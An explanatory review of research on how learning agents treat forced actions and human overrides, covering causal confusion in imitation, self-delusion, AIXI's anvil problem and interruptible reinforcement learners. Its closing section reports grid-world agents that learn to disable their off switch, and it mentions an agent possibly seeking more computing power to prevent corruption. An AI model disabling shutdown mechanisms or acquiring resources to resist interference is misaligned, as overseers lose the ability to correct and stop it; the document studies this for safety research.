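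They also tried running the candidate policies for a while, then asking the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagreed most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner gets into. But it closed only part of the gap on the two simple tasks and was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that a policy's agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to how well it scores.

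Running candidate policies is a kind of forced action because the agent must follow whichever hypothesis the procedure picks. It works because it creates situations that are missing from the demonstrations, such as a pedestrian in the road while the light is off. However, the evidence comes from simple tasks with a planted distraction. The method also needs inputs that already separate the relevant factors. Performance dropped when the researchers scrambled the car task's inputs so that each one mixed several factors.

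Later work has mostly dealt with particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tackles imitators that repeat the previous action, using only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies only the situation in which an episode starts. On two small control tasks, this worked nearly as well as removing the confusing inputs by hand, without any questions to an expert. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a coffee-making robot that finds the cup by looking at a bowl, because the two were always together in training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer a learner towards what matters.

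The only known general remedy is still to consult an expert while the learner acts, which takes a lot of the expert's time. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions, and driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Some researchers blame the change in situations once the learner takes over, rather than confusion about causes, but the practical problem is the same.

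### The prize and the frog

In the icy bridge example, a robot learns the wrong lesson from someone who knows more than it does. Ortega and colleagues describe what can happen when an imitator that has watched such a person starts to choose for itself. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The imitator watches many rounds without knowing beforehand where the prize is. It correctly concludes that the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

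When the imitator has to choose, its model gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In the rounds it has watched, whenever box 1 was opened, the prize was in it, so the same model now makes the imitator certain that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. The imitator has treated its own guess as evidence about the world, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

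The mathematics is short. Let θ be the location of the prize. If the imitator treats its pick as an observation, then P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. If it treats the pick as an intervention, then P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) stays at one half, and so does the predicted chance of a prize. Once the box is open and the outcome o is visible, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a),

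where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence in the choice itself. This is right for the imitator, whose choice did not depend on θ. The rule is older than today's language models, since *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) already updates beliefs by Bayes' rule but drops the evidence from past actions.

Self-delusion can survive repeated failure. Ortega and colleagues built a model of a demonstrator who plays five slot machines and knows which is best. The demonstrator picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose an imitator starts with no idea which is best, pulls machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is best is

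(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

The probability started at 0.2, so losing has made the agent more confident. If the agent treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. In one of the published runs, a self-deluding imitator played machine 3 on 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, even though machine 1 was the best. The self-deluding imitator settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In all three runs with interventions, the agent settled mostly on the right one.

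The remedy is to train the imitator with two separate error signals while the demonstrator is available to answer. The signal for observations is factual. The imitator predicts what is in the box it has opened, and training penalises it for giving a low probability to what is really there. The signal for actions is counterfactual. The imitator predicts which box the demonstrator would open, samples a box from that prediction and opens it. The demonstrator then reveals which box they would have opened, and training penalises the imitator for giving that box a low probability, regardless of which box it opened itself. Over many rounds, the imitator finds a frog in half the boxes it picks, so it learns to predict a frog with probability one half.

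This requires a demonstrator who can answer questions. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem in 2021. If the recorded demonstrator opened box 2 and the imitator picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 1 can't fill the gap, because in that round the prize was in box 1, and adding more recordings doesn't help. The problem is smaller if the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor, as they may be in many practical tasks.

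The data also don't determine which update is correct. Suppose both boxes stayed empty until someone chose, and a stagehand then put the prize in the chosen one. The recordings would look the same, but the imitator would be right to expect the prize every time. To rule this out, the imitator has to know, or assume, that the prize was in place before the choice.

Self-delusion seems related to ordinary observational confounding, although Ortega and colleagues call the two "unrelated" in a footnote. Both mistakes require a hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome, and both disappear if the learner can observe that factor. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) treats self-delusion as a form of causal confounding. The two mistakes do arise at different points. On the icy bridge, the operator's choices distort the data,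 so the robot's estimate is wrong from the start. The imitator may have a perfect model of the boxes and the demonstrator, and it goes wrong only when it enters its own choice into that model as though the demonstrator had made it.

### Which actions count as evidence

With forced actions, the two mistakes are opposites. If an operator who knows where the prize is makes the agent open box 1, that choice is good evidence about the prize, and the agent should use it. If the agent treats the choice as random, it may conclude that random picks usually win, which is the icy-bridge error. If it treats its own picks as an informed operator's, it deludes itself by taking its guesses as evidence about the prize. An agent whose log doesn't show who chose each action has to treat them all the same way and will be wrong about some.

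Douglas and colleagues show that training an agent on its own choices can correct the delusion. They first trained a small network on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct settings. The correct settings of the other five changed at random, and only the experts knew them. The network learned that whenever someone flips one of those five switches, it ends up in the right position. When the network played by itself, it guessed those five settings and predicted that the padlock would open. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, and a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

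The network's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, a rare example of a corrected belief with almost no change in performance. More expert recordings or a larger network would not have corrected the belief, because the network was already predicting the experts correctly. In principle, an operator's random script could have corrected it as well as the network's own attempts did, since the script's actions would not depend on the code either.

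The same researchers describe a related mistake, in which an agent underestimates how good its own future moves will be. In their card game, a player picks a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that has learned from random players and imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, but if it starts with a diamond, it plays the rest perfectly. An operator who forced a diamond in the first round and then let the model choose the rest would see it win every time. Those wins would be accurate evidence of what the model can do, which recordings of random players would never provide.

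Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful games eventually leads to the best policy. The proof assumes that the model starts with some chance of taking every action in every state, which is the coverage requirement again.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) generalises the prize-and-frog lesson to an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience. The agent treats its own actions as interventions, not evidence. After each step, it gives more weight to explanations that predicted what it observed, and ignores how well they predicted what it did. Otherwise it would come to favour whichever explanation happened to match its own random choices. Demonstrations do count as evidence, because the agent receives them as observations. By contrast, Joint AIXI, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures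 in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies, models its own actions the same way it models its observations.

Ortega proves that evidence about other people's actions can guide the agent's own if a coin flip decides, at each point where someone has to act, whether the agent sees the right action or has to supply it itself. The agent then makes a finite number of mistakes. For example, if the agent has to act three times out of four, there is always a single right action, and the agent's prior gave the true explanation a probability of one in a thousand, then the agent makes at most 3 × ln 1000, or about 21, mistakes on average over an unlimited future.

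The guarantee can fail in two ways. One is selection bias, which would arise in the river example if the operator took the wheel only on dry days. The other is that the agent can tell beforehand who is going to act, for instance because a lamp lights up when the operator takes over. The agent may then learn what happens when the lamp is on and nothing about what to do when it's off. The theorem covers only how closely the agent matches the demonstrated behaviour. Ortega does not claim that this behaviour earns the most reward or that it is safe.

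### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn from recordings alone how to run its own experiments on cause and effect. They trained a network to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the effects. It then used what it had found to make one particular variable as large as possible.

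In the training recordings, D never had any effect on E. The network then acted in systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, detected the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The network learned to test only those five, even for combinations absent from training.

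This is compatible with the prize-and-frog problem because the demonstrator with the boxes knows the answer from the start, and the recording doesn't show how. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' work starts without knowing the answer and finds it through recorded experiments, so the imitator can repeat the whole process. If an operator at the icy bridge always stopped to test the surface with one wheel before deciding, a robot could learn from recordings to do the same, and it would then have its own evidence about the ice.

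Explanations can also help with confounded recordings. In another task, the agent had to pick the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape, such as "this object is uniquely square", later chose by shape when each property singled out a different object, while agents given explanations about texture chose by texture. An explanation can therefore determine what a learner concludes from ambiguous experience, whether or not the explanation is true.

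Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, showed a similar ability. Lampinen and colleagues gave it four worked examples in which the relevant property was one of two, such as colour or shape. It could then find the answer when a third property was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Internet text contains many reports of experiments, and their results remain causal evidence for a model that only reads about them.

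The causal systems in these tests were small and had no feedback loops. The researchers also expect active training to produce more robust skills than passive training. Although the agents had learned how to experiment, they still needed to be able to do so after training, because observation alone was not enough to discover the new causal links.

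## Could overriding an ideal reasoner's actions teach it that it can be destroyed?

The mistaken beliefs so far concern things outside the agent, such as a bridge or a prize in a box, but an agent can also be wrong about itself. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know that its computer sits under a thin plate on its back, where a falling branch could crush it. The robot can't learn this by trial and error, because a trial that exposed the danger would destroy it. But an operator could tamper with the computer slightly, so that the wheels do something the robot didn't choose. From this, the robot might work out that its actions depend on the computer and that destroying the computer would destroy it.

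Researchers have mostly studied this possibility for AIXI, the theoretical agent that a dogmatic prior can trap. It has unlimited computing power, and because it is defined exactly, researchers can prove some things about what it would learn.

### How AIXI reasons

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. At each step it sends out an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that could turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of percepts, and it considers short programs more likely. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment ν, then AIXI predicts percepts with the mixture

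ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts ‖ actions),

where ν(percepts ‖ actions) is the probability that ν produces those percepts when the agent takes those actions. Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight. A program that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts out about 1,000 times less probable, and has to predict the percepts about 1,000 times better to catch up. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward.

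The actions are to the right of the double bar because AIXI doesn't predict them. It treats them as inputs that it sets, which makes them interventions.

No computer can calculate this sum. AIXItl, a computable variant, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. With l = 1000, a single decision would still take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Results about AIXI therefore concern what a perfect reasoner would conclude from its experience. A real machine could fall short for many other reasons.

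### The anvil problem

AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but can't be hurt by anything in the game. It also can't include itself among its hypotheses, because those are computable and AIXI isn't. AIXItl can't either, because it is longer than the l-bit limit on its hypotheses. Neither agent can represent the possibility that it is a physical machine in its environment. Critics have suggested that such an agent, if built, might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, which they call the anvil problem.

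AIXI can represent something close to death, a world in which the screen goes black after the anvil falls and the reward stays at zero forever. But it may assign this world a very low probability. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then outputs a black screen needs extra instructions for the change. If these take 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that continues as before, and nothing AIXI has observed favours it.

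### Xia's school

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents the dispute as a dialogue. Rob speaks for Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Xia is a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests giving AIXItl a scanner that reports the state of each of AIXItl's transistors. Rob replies that AIXItl could predict every reading and still not see the danger, because its equation is built on the assumption that its own reasoning will produce its future actions, whatever happens to the transistors.

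Xia then proposes training AIXI in a controlled environment, where supervisors would make changes to its hardware that are only just safe, such as holding a magnet to a fuse to slow its right arm. They would also lower the reward slightly whenever AIXI started to lift an anvil or went near a volcano. After enough of this training, AIXI should have an accurate model of its own hardware, and the supervisors could release it.

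One of Rob's three objections is that the punishments teach AIXI what its supervisors consider deadly, which may differ from what is actually deadly. If AIXI expects its supervisors to overlook some exotic threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to be careful.

Small, temporary punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, so jumping might seem worth trying. Supervisors could make the punishments grow towards the edge, until AIXI expected the punishment for falling to be about as large as all the reward it could ever get. But avoiding that one punishment might then dominate everything it did.

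Rob's last objection is that AIXI can see the supervisors' hands move towards the punishment button. It will suspect that there would be no punishment without the hands, and it can confirm this the first time it is alone near a cliff. AIXI would be right that the punishments depend on the supervisors, unlike a robot that mistakenly concludes that a bridge holds only when the operator drives. But the punishments carry no information about what happens at the bottom of the cliff.

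This is a strong objection to the punishments, but it doesn't apply to the magnet, which slows the arm whether or not anyone is watching. Tampering of this kind produces real evidence about the hardware, so better training would use more of it and fewer punishments. However, Rob points out that AIXI may forget the lesson if the supervisors tamper with its recent memories.

### Replies from researchers and commenters

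A commenter called Cyan replied that children make this kind of mistake, and that Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed without their parents' precautions. Bensinger accepted that any agent needs good data, but thought the key question was whether AIXI would ever grow up.

Three AIXI researchers also responded anonymously. One saw no real difference between an end to all observations and an endless black screen with the worst possible reward. They also argued that AIXI can already represent tampering. If any computable environment is changed so that, after step 718, choosing one action has the effect of another, the result is still computable, so AIXI has it among its hypotheses. If AIXI chose to move its left arm and then saw its right arm stretch out, it would update accordingly. Another researcher thought that AIXI's probability of its own death could get arbitrarily close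 to 1 after suitable experience, but wanted to see this proved or disproved.

Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter, later reported in the same discussion that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. When an agent with a camera writes on paper, it sees its hand holding the pen, and it can build a model of its body from such observations. Wyeth added that some of the programs AIXI considers run forever without producing more output. AIXI therefore considers histories that end, and an ending could sometimes be its most plausible hypothesis.

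Several commenters proposed experiments. One, matheist, suggested wiring several AIXItls to each other's inputs and dropping an anvil on one of them, so that the others would receive its garbled signals. Another, cromulented, objected that a twin's destruction is just another input to the survivor. itaibn0's proposal avoids this problem by running a single AIXI on several machines in different places. When someone destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act there, but it survives to learn from the loss.

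dankane made the proposal closest to an override. AIXI might notice a computer in the world, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own actions. It could then harmlessly alter BRAIN so that the two differed once, and see which one determined what happened. Bensinger answered that AIXI would still regard BRAIN as a tool, and that agents are less careful with tools than with themselves. dankane replied that if AIXI expects its actions to have no effect once BRAIN is gone, it already has a reason to protect BRAIN. This seems right about behaviour, because an agent that wants reward doesn't need a concept of death to avoid losing all control over its reward.

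All of this assumes that AIXI can notice a difference between what it chose and what happened, which depends on how it remembers a forced action.

### Two ways to remember a forced action

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them. Wyeth calls such interference action corruption. An operator's override is a deliberate form of it.

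Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether tampering could teach AIXI that its thinking is physical, before finding that they were using different definitions of AIXI. Under the usual definition, AIXI follows the policy that is best at the outset. This determines what it does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. There are at least two ways to define what it does then.

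One version of the agent, remembering AIXI, remembers the actions its body actually carried out and chooses the best continuation from there. It behaves as if it had watched the buttons and the screen while a clumsy friend played a game, and had then been handed the controller. It can learn about the game from those moves, so if an operator forces it across a bridge, it correctly updates its beliefs about the bridge. But it doesn't treat the friend's clumsiness as part of the game, so it learns nothing about its own vulnerability.

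The other version, which Wyeth and Hutter devised and which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, ignores the actions its body carried out. For every past step it works out what it would have chosen, given the percepts it received and its own recomputed earlier choices:

a\*ₜ = π(a\*₁ e₁ … a\*ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁).

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties so that it always gives a single action. Hardened AIXI treats the a\* as the actions it took. If it would have turned left but the operator sent it straight on, its history contains "left" followed by a picture of its wheels rolling straight ahead. To explain this, it needs a hypothesis in which something in the world turned "left" into "straight on".

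A small example shows how much the two versions can differ. A technician holds a magnetic coil near the robot's computer. While the coil is on, the robot turns left or goes straight at random, regardless of what it chose. The robot can see its wheels, but its camera misreads their direction 5 percent of the time. It starts with a probability of 0.01 that the coil randomises its moves and 0.99 that the coil is harmless. The table shows the probability of "randomises" if half the random moves match the robot's choices and the camera makes no errors.

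| Moves with the coil on | Remembering AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.98 |

For hardened AIXI, each mismatch between its choice and the picture multiplies the odds by 10, and each match multiplies them by 0.53. Remembering AIXI never sees a mismatch, because its history contains the moves that the wheels actually made. It interprets every forced move as a command that the hardware obeyed, so it becomes surer that the coil is harmless.

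Because its history leaves out the executed actions, hardened AIXI could also come to believe that left turns lead across rivers. The agent can avoid this error if it sees what its body did. If it can see its wheels, for example, it can learn from the same forced crossing both that the bridge holds and that the coil changes its moves.

### What the theorem proves

The main result about hardened AIXI is an exact equivalence with ordinary AIXI. Let μ be the true environment, and let f give the probability that the body carries out an action a′ when the agent has chosen a. Let μ_f be a second environment that takes the agent's choice, changes it according to f, passes the result to μ and returns the percept. Then hardened AIXI, acting in μ while f corrupts its actions, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting in μ_f without corruption. Because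 rewards are part of the percepts, its expected reward is the same too.

The proof is short. The probability of a sequence of percepts under corruption is a sum over all the sequences of actions that the body might have carried out. Each term multiplies, step by step,

μ(eᵢ | earlier percepts, a′₁ … a′ᵢ) · f(a′ᵢ | a\*ᵢ, history).

In general, we would also have to sum over the agent's possible choices at each step. But the percepts alone determine hardened AIXI's choice, so only a\*ᵢ remains. The resulting expression is the definition of μ_f with the a\* as its input. This step fails for remembering AIXI because its choices also depend on what its body did, so they vary from one term to the next.

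If μ and f are computable, then μ_f is among AIXI's hypotheses. Hardened AIXI therefore handles any computable pattern of overrides as well as ordinary AIXI handles an ordinary environment, whether the operator intervenes at random, only near water, or only when the robot is about to do something expensive. But the theorem sets no limit on how many overrides the agent needs before it understands them, and it doesn't show that the agent would learn that an anvil could destroy it. Hardened AIXI also shares AIXI's weaknesses, including its susceptibility to dogmatic priors.

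### From magnets to anvils

The argument that the agent would learn to avoid anvils is informal. Suppose engineers show a very good approximation of hardened AIXI plenty of data about the world, and also tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting damage. Because the effects of the tampering follow the laws of physics, the agent should give more weight to hypotheses in which its choices pass through a physical object subject to the same laws as everything else. These hypotheses predict that an anvil landing on the object would permanently interfere with the agent's choices, perhaps with zero reward from then on. The agent would then avoid the anvil without ever having been hit by one.

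Rob could object that every hypothesis that predicts disaster has a shorter alternative that fits the past equally well and predicts none. Whether this is true probably depends on how varied the tampering was. Suppose a special rule for one kind of interference (such as magnets, heat or low voltage) takes 20 bits, while a physical account of the whole chip takes 100 bits. After three kinds of tampering, the special rules are 40 bits shorter in total, and they predict nothing about anvils. After eight kinds, the physical account is 60 bits shorter, which makes it about 10¹⁸ times more probable. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an operator should try many kinds of interference rather than repeat one.

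The chip produces all of the agent's actions, not just the corrupted ones, so the same argument might also lead the agent to decide that its choices never matter. But an agent can hardly predict its own actions from the physics of its chip, whereas hardened AIXI always knows a\* exactly. So the hypothesis that its choices control its body plausibly makes better predictions as long as nobody interferes, though nobody has proved this.

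Wyeth acknowledges other limits. A real machine could only approximate a\*, and its approximations would improve with more computing power. It might see its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that it should acquire more computing power to prevent further corruption. Wyeth suspects this is possible but has not been able to prove it. Another limit is that hardened AIXI can discover that it is physical only through interference with its actions, and perhaps not from the existence of computers. By 2025, Wyeth no longer believed that AIXI theory could directly address the problems of agents with limited computing power.

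### Joint AIXI and the echo

A more direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Hutter mentioned this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as the only alternative to AIXI's mixture that still seemed possible. Wyeth and Hutter analyse it as "joint AIXI" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the actions well, so a forced action counts as evidence even before its outcome arrives.

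Joint AIXI is tested on about the simplest environment there is. The agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily because the echo environment is one of its hypotheses, with a fixed prior weight, and that hypothesis predicts every echo with certainty. The probability that AIXI gives to an unbroken run of echoes can therefore never fall below that weight, however long the run, so its predictions must become accurate.

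Joint AIXI has no such protection. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the run of echoes goes to zero. Along that sequence, its probability for the next echo is infinitely often too low by at least some fixed amount. It has no hypothesis about echoes alone, since every hypothesis has to account for the actions too, and actions that no program predicts can keep disrupting the weights it gives its hypotheses.

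This result gives an operator little reason to worry. No program can generate the harmful sequence, so an operator couldn't produce it with a computer even on purpose. If a program scripts every action in a rollout, the whole history of the echo environment is computable, and joint AIXI will learn to predict it. The same holds, with probability one, if coin flips decide the actions. Occasional overrides are harder to assess because joint AIXI, which isn't computable, chooses the actions in between. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst possible actions because they couldn't guarantee anything about the agent's own actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence itself.

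Normalising joint AIXI's probabilities is a small change that gives a much stronger guarantee. Its probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, say 0.6 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0, with the missing 0.3 representing the possibility that the history stops. Normalising divides each probability by the total, which gives 0.86 and 0.14. Joint AIXI then learns to predict the percepts of every deterministic environment, no matter who picks the actions or how.

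This guarantee covers an operator's overrides, but only in the limit and only for the consequences of actions actually taken. It doesn't cover environments that involve chance, such as a bridge on which one crossing in ten fails at random. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to such environments, though the question is open.

Normalising also creates a problem if the agent is supposed to learn that it can die. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions an interpretation in which the missing probability is the probability of the agent's death. Normalising removes that probability, so the agent becomes certain that its history will never stop, although it could still predict an endless black screen.

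### Agents that expect to be themselves

Joint AIXI's basic problem is that its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Wyeth solves this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones from experience, instead of assuming that it will stick to a plan. After some bad visits to the radioactive rooms, it can predict that it would misbehave there, and so avoid them.

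If the corruption leaves every action a fixed minimum chance of happening at each step, the agent's estimates of its actions' value become correct, including the effects of future corruption. This is another version of the requirement that the data cover every action. Self-reflective AIXI handles one case worse than hardened AIXI. If a faulty controller always swaps "left" and "straight on", hardened AIXI can learn to choose "left" to go straight. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it is trying to carry out, so it chooses "straight on" and turns left.

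An agent that predicts its own actions can also form a new kind of mistaken belief. In an example that Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't sure that it won't choose to sink once it is in the water. So it never jumps in and never finds out that it would swim. An operator could help by pushing it in and then leaving it alone, because the agent would see itself swim. Moving its arms for it would be less useful, since the strokes would show what the operator does.

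Overrides could also make such an agent's beliefs about itself less accurate. If its record doesn't mark which actions were forced, and an operator repeatedly pulls it back from the shore, the agent may conclude that it tends to turn back on its own.

Wyeth offered a theorem that a self-predicting agent does as well as AIXI when nobody interferes, provided it starts out trusting itself enough, but has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can undervalue actions that it doesn't take. The optimality proof for an older design, Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about its own policy and about the environment, also has a gap. It relied on a condition about the agent's behaviour off its usual path. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), nobody has shown that this condition holds for any choice of policies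 and environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the proof by making Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action, which makes it nearly optimal without the extra condition. These are forced actions chosen by chance rather than by a careful operator, so one of them may eventually be "sink".

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* go further and let their beliefs about themselves and the world depend on each other. They treat their choices as part of the universe's natural course, not as interventions from outside, so their actions are evidence about the kind of universe they live in. This helps them cooperate with similar agents, but the paper warns that it can make dogmatic beliefs worse. An agent that leaves its usual path may take that alone as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

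Suppose such an agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bad universe, in which it leaves its path half the time and never gets a reward for doing so. In the good universe, it leaves its path only 1 percent of the time and gets a reward on half of those occasions. An operator now forces it off the path, and it gets no reward. The agent's probability of the bad universe rises from 0.1 to 0.18 if it treats the move as an intervention, but to 0.92 if it treats the move as its own choice. A reward would have ruled out the bad universe in either case, so an operator who forces this kind of agent to act should start with actions that are almost certain to be rewarded. The theory leaves out cases in which the environment modifies an agent's policy, so it gives the agent no way to distinguish a forced action from its own choice.

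## What does a reinforcement learner take from a human override?

Many of the agents people override today are reinforcement learners, which are far from ideal reasoners and may keep only an estimate of how much reward each action brings. What such an agent learns from an override depends mainly on which action its designer logs and how the agent estimates the value of what comes next.

### Two logs of one correction

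Suppose a self-driving car on a coast road selects "left", towards a cliff. A human steers right instead, and the car stays on the road and earns a reward of 1. If the log records the car's intended action, it pairs "left" with a safe stretch of road and a reward of 1. A learner trained on this log will rate steering towards cliffs as highly as ordinary driving, and the car will drive off the cliff the first time nobody intervenes.

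A log of executed actions records "right" instead of the "left" that the car selected. The car correctly learns that steering right keeps it on the road, but nothing about the cliff. Suppose it keeps a separate value for each action and starts with the false belief that "left" is a shortcut worth 2. After a thousand corrections, that value is still 2 and the car still selects "left".

The same log works much better when the operator forces an action that the agent avoids. After a forced crossing, the delivery robot's log shows "cross" and what followed, so the estimated value of crossing can move towards the truth. A standard learner moves its old estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If the estimate for crossing starts at 0.235, a success counts as 1 and the fraction is 0.1, the estimate passes the road's 0.5 after five successes in a row, whereas the Bayesian robot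 needed only two. The standard learner has no hypotheses about planks, so its speed depends on the fraction its designer picked rather than on how strong the evidence is.

An operator can correct an agent's undue pessimism about an action by forcing the agent to take it. Many real overrides block actions instead, because operators often step in to prevent damage, and blocking an action leaves any undue optimism about it uncorrected.

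### How four learners treat the next step

Langlois and Everitt call their model of overrides a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ and a probability for each next state s′ after action a in state s. Their version adds

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the agent carries out a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides this is just the policy's own probability, π(a | s). Since P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model even covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act. It also covers faulty motors.

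Three of the learners they study estimate values. All three log the executed action and update its value Q(s, a) in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, α is the fraction by which the estimate moves, and V(s′) is the estimated worth of the next state. Only V(s′) differs between them:

- Q-learning uses the highest value of any action available in s′.
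- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's policy and uses its value, even if an override then prevents that action.
- Empirical Sarsa waits to see which action the agent carries out in s′, forced or not, and uses the value of that one.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a human then shuts it down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. Suppose the robot does one job a day, going outside takes one step and γ is 0.9. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa then value going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot goes out. Empirical Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays in and sorts. The trip is worth 0.9 if the human never interrupts again and 0.45 if the interruptions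 continue.

The fourth learner, evolution strategies, tries many slightly different policies and shifts towards those that earn the most in total, without estimating the values of single actions. Since it measures that total with the overrides in place, it optimises for a world with overrides and would also end up sorting boxes.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the correct values for the world without overrides, whatever pattern the overrides follow, though virtual Sarsa's policy must also come to favour the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa converges to values that take future overrides into account, provided a stable set of such values exists, which is not always the case.

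All of these results require the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always stops the car from steering left at the cliff violates this condition, so the results don't apply and the car's learned value for "left" never changes. Random exploration doesn't help, because the supervisor also overrides random attempts to steer left.

Q-learning with a log of executed actions looks like a good choice for an operator who wants to correct the bridge robot. The robot learns from a forced crossing how much reward crossing brings, without learning to expect another override. As long as its observations don't reveal who was driving, it also can't conclude that the bridge holds only when the operator drives.

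### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt trained all four learners in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, there is a bottle of whisky on the route. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so the goal is harder to reach.

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
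|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa plan as though every move they select will happen, so they see no benefit in disabling the switch and no drawback to the whisky's reward. The other two learners have learned that the agent's moves sometimes fail, so they avoid both the supervisor and the whisky. Learners that account for overrides also behaved differently from those that don't in another experiment, where the overrides depended on the agent's whole policy.

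No learner handled both supervisor overrides and drunkenness correctly, but one system can ignore some overrides and learn from others if its designer logs them differently. The log should contain the executed action when a supervisor intervenes, and the action the agent selected when the agent is drunk. Q-learning would then treat stumbling as an effect of drinking whisky and learn to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the interference depends on the action selected at that moment, and not on the rest of the policy.

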